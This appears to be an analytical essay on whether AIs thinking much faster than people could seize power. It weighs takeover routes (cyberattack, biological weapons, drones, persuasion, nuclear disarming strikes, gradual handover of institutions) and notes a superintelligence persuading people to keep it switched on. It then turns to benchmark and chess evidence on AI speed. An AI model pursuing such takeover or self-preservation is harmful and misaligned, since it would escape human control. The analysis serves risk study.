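Hostile AIs might not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky describes a scenario in which AIs of roughly human ability take power from humanity. They need "human-like skills", the aim of disempowering people, and a population about as large as ours or larger. Copying can supply that population, and fewer copies are needed if each one thinks faster than a person. Eighty million AIs that each think 100 times faster than a person can do as much thinking as eight billion people.

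That comparison covers only thinking. People also have hands, and they run the power stations. But most of the eight billion are busy with other things and disagree with each other, while copies of one AI might all work on the same plan. Copies that had spent years on different jobs, though, might develop different goals.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book, doubts that more intelligence brings correspondingly more power. Rob Bensinger paraphrases and answers him in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. In Bensinger's paraphrase, Davis argues that elephants have larger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison, and that squirrels' quickness gives them no decisive advantage over turtles. He also argues that running faster only saves time,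 because a slower system could eventually do whatever a faster one does.

Bensinger answers that he is worried because AI would save time. At a million times human speed, scientist AIs would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. He compares them to someone who travels a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want. That person, he says, could conceivably become dominant in wealth and power.

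The comparison overstates the AI's advantage. The time traveller arrives with the results of a thousand years of experiments, whereas an AI that has only thought for a thousand years has untested ideas. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that the resources to build something like a particle accelerator may matter more than thinking speed, in which case people would find it easier to monitor the AI. But Davis's point is also weak when someone is trying to stop the attack, because a slower attacker may be stopped before it finishes.

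### How far ahead anyone can plan

A plan to take over the world would have to withstand many unexpected events. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argues that unpredictability limits what any intelligence can do, because errors in a forecast grow the further ahead it extends. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days, and thinking faster would not make the measurements more precise.

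In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala quotes Lawrence's argument and accepts that there is a limit, but doubts that people are close to it. His main evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting contest with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a given date. Its best forecasters, called superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified material. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the project's other forecasters predicted events 100 days away, and at least some of them spent only a few hours a day on it. Sotala cites an estimate that a person's mental simulation handles only about three causes at once, and concludes that an AI able to weigh many more could do better still.

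The contest is weak evidence about conquest, though, because its questions had clear answers and fairly close deadlines, and the people involved weren't changing their plans to prove the forecasters wrong. In an earlier study of long-range political forecasts, Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Sotala also reviews how people become experts, which helps show where fast learning is useful. People need a field with stable patterns and quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both, but intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right, so experience improves them much less. An AI could work through stored feedback at its own speed, for instance by predicting what people say next in recorded conversations. Sotala thinks it could also learn software security largely without acting on the outside world. But there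 are no records of wars between superintelligent AIs and human governments for it to learn from, however fast it reads.

Sotala therefore thinks an AI could respond to each turn of events sooner and better than its opponents, and doesn't expect it to work out a complete plan of conquest in advance. He considers takeovers within days or weeks plausible, mainly because he found no firm lower limit on the time they would take, which doesn't show how one would happen. He also sets aside how other AI systems of the time might detect a hostile AI and react to it.

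### Opponents who adapt

Other AI systems could cancel much of a hostile AI's speed advantage. A commenter under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* asks why nobody would have had an AI only somewhat faster than a human before the very fast one appeared. If a hostile AI thinks 1,000 times faster than people and its opponents run systems that think 800 times faster, it is only 1.25 times faster than those systems. But wherever a person has to approve the opponents' response, the hostile AI regains its full 1,000-fold advantage.

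The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers a state that uses such AI in war. He points out that armies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can come by either of two roads and the defender can guard only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, the attacker meets an unguarded road half the time. An AI can't improve on that by predicting the toss, though it might find a third road or see how the coin landed.

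Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, and French and British forces moved into the Low Countries. If Allied generals had understood sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they could have surrounded the advancing Germans. An AI might have identified the German plan as the best available gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. Faster planning might have improved the odds a little by giving the Allies less time to understand, but it would not have made the tanks go faster.

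He thinks an AI has its best chance of far outperforming people in cyberattacks, but he sees a limit even there. Critical systems can be air-gapped, or kept off every outside network, and he thinks an AI would have no reliable way to reach them. Investigators believe the Stuxnet worm did cross an air gap, reaching isolated machines at an Iranian enrichment plant on USB sticks, but somebody had to carry the sticks in.

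New weapons also lead to new defences. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing what it lost, and factory output would limit how hard it could fight. Winning on the battlefield wouldn't guarantee political control either. The United States had enough military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq, but it could not impose the kind of government it wanted. Weisiger expects AI propaganda to make occupation harder, because people who suspect they are hearing it would resist more.

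Weisiger's argument works best when the lead is modest and the opponent is well equipped. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers could develop nets and jammers because they survived the first drones long enough to study them. An opponent that lost its communications, power and air defences on the first day might not be able to develop countermeasures. Weisiger also writes about states, which want to govern what they win, whereas an AI with aims of its own might not care whether anyone obeyed it afterwards.

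### One success or success everywhere

Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive if its holder has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The leaders of an international AI project could have such an advantage without conquering anyone if a treaty strictly punished countries that broke away. But the holder has to prevail against every serious rival, while an attacker may need to succeed only once to cause a catastrophe.

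If an attacker faces twenty rivals and has an independent 90% chance of beating each one, it beats all twenty with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. A much weaker attacker that makes twenty independent attempts at a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of succeeding at least once.

If speed only allows more attempts, the chance of a catastrophe grows at most in proportion to the number of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, two attempts give a 19% chance of catastrophe and twenty give 88%, so ten times as many attempts make a catastrophe only 4.6 times as likely. If speed helps against each rival, the chance of domination, which requires beating them all, can rise much more steeply. An attacker with an even chance against each of twenty rivals beats them all about once in a million tries. Raising its chance against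 each from 50% to 90% makes beating them all more than 100,000 times as likely. This calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is rarely true. Rivals that use the same software may be beaten together, and rivals that warn each other become harder to beat.

A catastrophe can also be enormous without ending humanity or human control. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future as separate outcomes, each of which needs its own explanation. For a catastrophe that leads to any of them, they write the probability as

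P = p × (1 − Q),

where p is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that humanity then avoids all three outcomes. They don't estimate either number. If p were 10% and Q were 95%, P would be 0.5%. A fast attacker mainly raises p, by acting before anyone can intervene. Q depends more on how scattered the survivors are and what they can rebuild. An AI that was still active and hostile could lower Q as well, by hunting for survivors or stopping repairs, which a one-off disaster would not do.

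### Nuclear weapons as a limit

Nuclear weapons are the hardest defence for a would-be ruler of the world to overcome. Weisiger argues that they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that even one getting through could be intolerable. He finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders trying to disarm a nuclear power by force.

The arithmetic supports him as long as the weapons fail independently. If a country has 200 of them and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each one. Thinking faster might help an AI find submarines in sensor data, but it would still have to get sensors and weapons to where the submarines are.

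According to Pimpale, deterrence requires leaders who are able and willing to retaliate, weapons that survive the first strike, and punishment that the attacker cares about. Deterrence could still fail if one of these conditions is not met. A cyberattack on the command system might stop every launch at once, so the attacker would need one success instead of 200. Strong missile defences or shelters could make retaliation bearable. An AI with aims of its own might not care about losing cities, and it might have copies in the country that wanted to retaliate. It would still care about electricity and chips as long as it depended on people to supply them.

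Analysts disagree about how far technology could weaken deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile shield. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them, a comparison for which they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that we have thought of everything, but it doesn't show how likely a disarming strike is, because anyone could use it to dismiss any proposed limit on AI's abilities.

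Fear of a disarming first strike could start a nuclear war even if no country had the weapons to carry one out. Leaders who fear such a strike may launch sooner in a crisis, or let machines decide whether to launch. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision. They doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it saw the other's AI going through an intelligence explosion. The race could then cause a catastrophe before anyone gained a decisive advantage.

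### Which steps speed shortens

Pimpale lists eight routes by which an actor might gain a decisive advantage, including a strike on an opponent's nuclear forces, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns". He expects the first dangerous technology to be one that people already foresee, because an early superintelligence would reach the easier inventions first. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, about thirty years before anyone built one. The table takes five of the more familiar routes and sorts their steps by whether faster thinking shortens them. The sorting is a rough judgement, since nobody has timed these steps.

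| Route | Faster thinking shortens | Faster thinking doesn't shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finding flaws, writing and testing programs, choosing the next move | Waiting for people to make mistakes, reaching isolated machines |
| Biological weapons | Reading and planning | Laboratory work, production, the spread of a disease |
| Drones | Design, coordination, choice of targets | Manufacture, transport, flight, resupply |
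| Persuasion | Studying people, writing messages, holding many conversations | Building trust, votes, decisions by committees |
| Industrial capture | Design, trading, management | Building factories and power stations, mining, permits |

Cyberattack is probably the route to dominance that speed shortens most, and Pimpale notes that it requires only a computer. One flaw in widely used software could bring down many services at once. But Weisiger observes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even though Russia has had strong reason to try in Ukraine. A single blackout can kill people, but to dominate through cyberattacks, an attacker would have to keep essential systems down in every rival country while millions of people worked to restore them.

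One successful biological attack could cause a global catastrophe, because a contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. Preparing such an attack is mostly physical work. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that good answers to scientific questions don't show that someone could succeed in a laboratory, and that any claim about AI's help needs a comparison with people who use ordinary sources. Speed might shorten the planning from months to days without shortening the laboratory work. A biological weapon is also a poor means of domination, since it would threaten the attacker's own population. Pimpale remarks that a terrorist group might accept the death of almost everyone, but a democratic state could never treat this as an option. An AI can't fall ill, but it would lose the people who maintain its hardware.

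Drones are closer to ordinary warfare. An AI could direct thousands of them at once, which human pilots would struggle to do, but someone has to manufacture them first. Pimpale distinguishes weapons that a state can openly threaten to use from those that work only if nobody knows about them. An AI company's secret drone swarm would depend on secrecy in this way. The company would have to build and store it without the government noticing, and the longer production took, the more chances the government would have to discover it. A government with its own factories could build drones openly, but then its rivals would build defences.

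Persuading one person is very different from persuading a whole population. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence might talk people into leaving it switched on, and they quote a suggestion that it could send engineering instructions to weaker governments with a promise of world domination. Either plan might need only a few people to agree. Persuading a population is slower, and Weisiger doubts that perfect wording could turn people against their core interests. A fast AI could try millions of messages, but would have to wait for people to react before learning which ones worked.

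Industrial capture, in which an actor gains control of much of the economy, probably has the slowest steps of the five. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that the factories, energy supplies and legal permits would take years or decades. One commenter replies that microscopic machines could copy themselves every 100 seconds, collect uranium from the sea, and produce a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. Another points out that seawater contains very little uranium. On the figures given, each bomb would require nearly two cubic kilometres of water (the commenter says eighteen, apparently an arithmetic error), so a million would require about half of the Mediterranean. Copying would slow down once the machines had to fetch their materials from far away.

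But AI systems might gain control of an economy without seizing any factories. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how institutions could hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, until people no longer had a practical way to take them back. Speed would matter mainly because it made the AI cheaper and more useful than human staff. Defenders would have no attack to detect, and institutions could make each transfer as slowly as they liked.

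## How fast AI systems learn and work compared with people

Researchers can measure how fast an AI system learns by the hours it takes to reach a given skill or by the amount of experience it needs to get there. The same system can look thousands of times better than a person on the first measure and a hundred times worse on the second.

### AlphaZero's four hours

DeepMind's program AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and learned each game by playing against itself, starting with random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that after four hours it played better chess than Stockfish, a champion program that was already superhuman. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess over nine hours of training. If it played at an even rate, it had played about 19 million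 of them when it overtook Stockfish.

AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaZero surpassed that version of AlphaGo after eight hours of training and, by the same reckoning, about 5 million games. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lee had probably played around 50,000 games in his life. If those games took him 25 years, AlphaZero needed about 1/27,000 of the time but 100 times as many games.

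Both ratios are rough. Google DeepMind (2018) later gave 30 hours for Go instead of eight, which would cut the first ratio to about 7,300. The second ratio leaves out what Lee learned from teachers and from watching other people play, although he would have had to study millions of games to close the gap. A better learning method had already narrowed the gap, since AlphaZero needed about a twentieth as many games as AlphaGo, which learned from 100 million or more before it faced Lee.

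Much of AlphaZero's speed in learning chess came from using 5,000 specialised chips to play games at the same time. Each chip took about four seconds per game, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to play the 19 million games that AlphaZero played in four hours.

AlphaZero could practise like this because a computer can reproduce chess exactly. An attacker can copy a hospital's software and test it in the same way, but can't make exact copies of the hospital's staff to practise on. DeepMind also trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, so learning chess did not help it learn shogi.

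### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of machine intelligence, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently AI systems learn in unfamiliar situations, where they can't rely on millions of practice games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square, but gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

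Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the human baseline, h, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An AI that finishes the level in a actions scores

(h/a)²,

with a cap that gives only a little extra credit for beating the baseline. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, so an AI that matches people on the first three and completes no more scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average of the scores for each game.

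ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, and the game doesn't change while the player thinks. A model could therefore spend a week on every move without lowering its score. The score measures sample efficiency and gives almost no information about k.

At ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% under a second set of conditions (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

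An average person would score below 100%. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished all its levels. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% comes from a separate, harder set that ARC Prize keeps private, so even the lower of its two scores may be above the average person's.

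### Why one model got two scores

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. OpenAI had investigated the official harness in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. Models like Sol reason privately before they answer, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

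OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, summarising a long conversation so that it can continue. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also used about a sixth as many output tokens, the words and pieces of words it writes, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort.

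| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better on the lowest reasoning setting with its memory intact than on the highest setting without it. For learning over many turns, keeping earlier conclusions helped more than extra thought on each move.

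Comparing scores from the two harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. The fair comparison over time is 0.50% to 62.7%, still a huge rise in six months. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that he accepts different settings for different companies' models if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

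The Provider Adapter contains no hints about particular games. Some other harnesses do, and their results transfer badly. One harness, which researchers had built around a few of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

### How efficiently Astra learned

On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed, on average, slightly less than half as many actions. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games the systems could solve. They found instead that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

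After this result, it is hard to claim that AI always learns less than people from each observation. The evidence for that view comes mostly from training, when language models read far more text than any child hears. Astra had already been trained when it started a new game, just as the testers already had a lifetime of experience. A system can acquire general knowledge very inefficiently and then use it to learn a new game from a few moves.

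Astra's notes partly explain how it did this. It reduced each game to a compact set of rules and positions, in a shorthand it invented as it went along. In another experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. It could then test plans in its own model of the game without using any actions.

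One reason to be careful with the result is that the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same effect, whereas people can respond differently to the same action. ARC Prize also warns that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

Practice on similar puzzles could also have helped. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't include it. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, but we can't tell from scores alone whether a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar games.

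Astra's learning was also expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. That difference may not last, because Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, $340 would fall to about $5 in three years.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* names newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. With the Provider Adapter, Astra already scores close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark can hardly show whether these newer models learn better than Astra.

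### Memory within a session and between sessions

The harness experiments, in effect, tested memory. A language model's short-term memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. In October 2026, all ten leading models in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on a weekly model ranking, had windows of about a million tokens. That is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

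When a session ends, a model loses the contents of even a large context window unless another program has saved the text. Within a session, OpenAI notes that performance can suffer slightly as the window fills, and compaction keeps only what the summary includes. A clerk who has worked at a hospital for a year remembers which doctor never checks her email, but a model that had worked there as long would have that information only if it was in its notes and the model retrieved the right one.

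Researchers want models to keep learning after release, which they call continual learning. Changing the weights is fairly easy, but the same weights store both old and new knowledge, so training on new material can damage earlier skills. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. Protecting the old weights too strictly makes it hard for the model to learn anything new.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of work published since 2020, analyses the problem in terms of collision, isolation and fusion. New knowledge may collide with old knowledge in the same weights. Developers can isolate the new knowledge, for example in a small set of extra weights, or try to fuse it with the old, commonly by mixing old examples into the new training data. Isolation protects what the model already knew but makes it harder for old and new knowledge to support each other.

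Continual learning was still an open problem in 2026. *Beyond Static Models* describes the central task as moving from static training to continually evolving knowledge, and the title of *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) suggests the same shift. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) examines the conflict between keeping old skills and learning new ones. Another approach, as in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), improves the notes an agent keeps instead of changing its weights.

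Copies of a hostile AI can share written notes within minutes, but some skills are hard to write down. The AI could record that a certain clerk answers emails quickly, but it might not be able to record how an experienced fraudster judges when someone is becoming suspicious.

### How fast people and models put out work

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that people output only about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a skilled typist who writes 120 words a minute hits about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit of information, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second.

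A language model that serves customers over the internet produces roughly 100 tokens a second. At about four letters per token, that is 400 letters a second, or around 400 bits using the same estimate of one bit per letter, which is 40 times the typist's rate.

For finished prose, k can be much higher than 40, because few people compose as fast as they type. It can also be lower, because a model may write thousands of tokens of private reasoning before making a single useful move. When OpenAI changed Sol's harness, Sol wrote a sixth as much and its score nearly tripled. ARC Prize found that Astra finished games about 3.7 times faster on the Provider Adapter than on the Standard harness, counting only games it solved on both. The model was the same in each comparison, so a value of k measured on one harness could be several times too low or too high for another.

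### Three figures from programming

Anthropic asks its Claude models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. It reports that the speed-up had reached about 52 times in April 2026. This figure measures how much faster the program runs, not how fast Claude works.

The 52-fold speedup measures how much faster the program runs, not how fast Claude works. A model that found the improvements in ten minutes would get the same figure as one that took ten hours. The result is evidence that Claude is good at improving code, and it matters for the pace of AI research if researchers spend much of their time waiting for training runs. But a gain on a small test program may not carry over to software that engineers have already spent years tuning, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figure.

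The port of Bun is better evidence about elapsed time. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and in 2026 AI took 11 days to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Genewein and colleagues give its size as 500,000 lines, which is about 45,000 lines a day. A programmer writing 500 lines a day would have needed 1,000 working days, or about four years.

The comparison still doesn't give k for a single mind, since copies working side by side can produce the same total. Rewriting an existing program also suits AI unusually well, because the old version shows exactly what the new one should do. An AI can run both, compare the results and correct its mistakes without asking anyone. Writing a new program for people who haven't decided what they want would involve a lot more waiting for their decisions.

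The third figure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To find it, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The time horizon is often mistaken for a measure of speed because its unit is hours. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, but the model itself might take half an hour or two days.

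Suppose two models both have a ten-hour horizon. On a task that takes a person ten hours, the first model takes half an hour and the second takes ten hours, so k is 20 for the first and 1 for the second. A third model might answer a hundred times faster than a person but fail at everything that takes a person more than five minutes. Its horizon on METR's measure would rightly be very short, because the horizon reflects how long and difficult a task a model can handle.

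The failures also reduce speed. If the half-hour model succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, it needs two attempts on average, or one hour, to do ten hours of human work. That assumes each attempt can be checked instantly. If a person has to spend two hours checking each one, the average rises to five hours, and the model is only twice as fast as a person.

### Faster coding without many more releases

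Software companies have run into this kind of delay. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, that would happen if coding had taken about 36% of the time behind each release and nothing else had become faster.

The full explanation may be more complicated. Some of the additional coding may have gone into changes that nobody needed, and a release can contain more than it used to. But people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and fix whatever breaks, and more code gives them more to review.

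Attackers can skip some of this work. A thief who writes a program to break into one hospital has no customers to satisfy and no release date to agree on, so the study may understate how much criminals gain from faster coding. The hospital's software suppliers can't skip much of it. Even if AI helps them write a patch in minutes, they still have to test it before release, because a faulty patch could shut down a ward.

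## What games show about speed, skill and resources

When programmers get faster, much else about their company changes too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of speed. Chess allows a cleaner test because an organiser can take a piece away from a superhuman program, or give its human opponent more time, and see how the results change.

### Ratings and handicaps

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings, D, predicts the stronger player's expected score per game, E, with a draw counting as half a point:

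E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, and one rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. International Masters are typically rated around 2400, and the best grandmasters are above 2700. The same formula can convert a player's actual score into a performance rating, the rating that would have predicted that score. Someone who scores 76% against opponents averaging 2000 has a performance rating of 2200.

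A strong player can make a game fairer by giving odds, which means starting without some pieces. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs odds-playing programs, thinks these values apply to the end of a game, not the start. If one particular pawn counts as 1 at the start, he values a missing knight at about 3, a missing rook at about 4 and a missing queen at about 8.

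### Playing without a rook in Jerusalem

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results of a November 2025 event at a Jerusalem chess club, where 19 people played special versions of Leela, a superhuman open-source chess program. In 31 games Leela started without a rook, a handicap most people had assumed would let a master win. Each human had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz (fast chess) speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card.

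Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. It scored 22 out of 31 points, or 71%, for a performance rating of 2321.

A rook down, Leela is in a lost position, so it can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. It kept the games complicated until its opponent overlooked something. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with a strong program's. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97%, while some people lost with 90% to 92%. Typically, the losing player made one serious error that made the game close, then several small ones that lost it.

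### What 24 times as much thinking time is worth

Kaufman compared these games with blitz games in which Leela started without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Most of the grandmasters had three minutes, plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against opponents with an average rating of 2714, which gave it a performance rating of 2909. Its performance rating in the slow games was 588 points lower. Leela played fast in both, so Kaufman infers that the extra time is worth about 600 rating points to humans. The usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500.

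In a 60-move blitz game, a human has 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move, or 5 minutes in total. In the Jerusalem games, a human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, or 120 minutes over 60 moves. That is 24 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling of thinking time corresponds to roughly 130 points.

This is one of the few estimates of how much speed alone helps against an opponent. A player with 24 times as much time is in much the same position as a mind that thinks 24 times as fast (k = 24) and plays on the same clock as everyone else. Against an equally skilled opponent with no extra time, that player's 600-point advantage predicts a score near 97%.

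A 24-fold increase in speed less than doubles the score of a player facing an equal opponent, from 50% to 97%. Weaker players gain proportionally more. The score of someone 600 rating points behind rises about 16-fold, from 3% to 50%, and that of someone 1,200 points behind rises about 31-fold, from 0.1% to 3%. Only the last gain exceeds the increase in speed, and that player still loses nearly every game. If the slower games are worth 500 rating points instead of 600, even the weakest player's score rises less than 24-fold.

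The figure of 600 is uncertain because the two sets of games differed in more than time. The blitz players were elite grandmasters, while the Jerusalem players were rated from 1900 to 2463. Twelve of the 17 rook-odds players in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings do. The Jerusalem players also played for prize money, and the organisers ruled out cheating, so conditions were stricter than in most online games. A rating earned in slow games may also not be equivalent to the same rating earned in blitz.

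Leela's results also depend on its settings, which assume an opponent strong enough to score evenly at the given odds. It therefore often allows early draws, which weaker players accept. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2417. Using that figure reduces the gap to 492 points, or about 107 per doubling. Over only 31 games, luck can shift a performance rating by 100 points or more.

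### A queen for a knight

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test for the program, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score against Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games played within 16 hours.

At first most players had three minutes for the whole game. After 300 games Leela was scoring over 86% against the strongest of them, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Even then, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, had a winning score, at 20 to 14. The next best was International Master Felix Xie, who scored 25 to 32, and nobody else scored much above 30%.

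The extra second after every move lowered Leela's performance by more than 100 points. It usually took more than 70 moves to beat Leela, so a player gained at least 70 seconds, about 39% more than the original 180. At 130 points per doubling, that should have been worth only about 60 points. But people had practised on the faster games before they played most of the slower ones, and the added second also makes it harder to run out of time in a winning position.

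Practice helped Xiong, who had a losing record on his first day and said that his many earlier games against the queen-odds program had been useful. Leela doesn't learn from one game to the next, so he could study an opponent that stayed the same. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a program could in principle study a player's past games and predict their mistakes. An AI that did this during a conflict would be much harder to figure out than Leela was.

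Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, found that extra material helped him less than he had expected against the chess program Leela. He lost a blitz match 14 to 2 when Leela played without a knight, and still lost 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without a rook (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Leela ran on a faster graphics card in the rook match, though Kaufman thinks this made only a modest difference. A much slower pace seems to help more. *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* mentions an unnamed grandmaster who lost only 5.5 to 4.5 at knight odds with 20 minutes plus five seconds a move.

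### When extra material wins anyway

Far weaker players can beat a superhuman chess program if it starts with a large enough handicap. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, whose rating is about 1100, describes playing Stockfish. Stockfish's estimated rating is 3549, so the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten.

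The method was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual piece values, titotal started with 39 points of material against the program's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, so the 9-point lead would grow from 30% of the program's material to 50%. Fewer pieces also leave the program fewer ways to set traps.

When Stockfish played without two bishops, titotal won about half of a handful of games, but when Stockfish played without a rook, titotal needed roughly 50 games to win once. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game, so at first titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, most of the lead had gone. Armies and factories can also be of little help if a fast opponent does its damage before anyone can mobilise them.

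| Program | What it gave up | Opponent | Score for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Knight | Nakamura, blitz | 14–2 |
| Leela | Rook | Nakamura, blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Leela | Rook | Jerusalem players, slow games | 22–9 |
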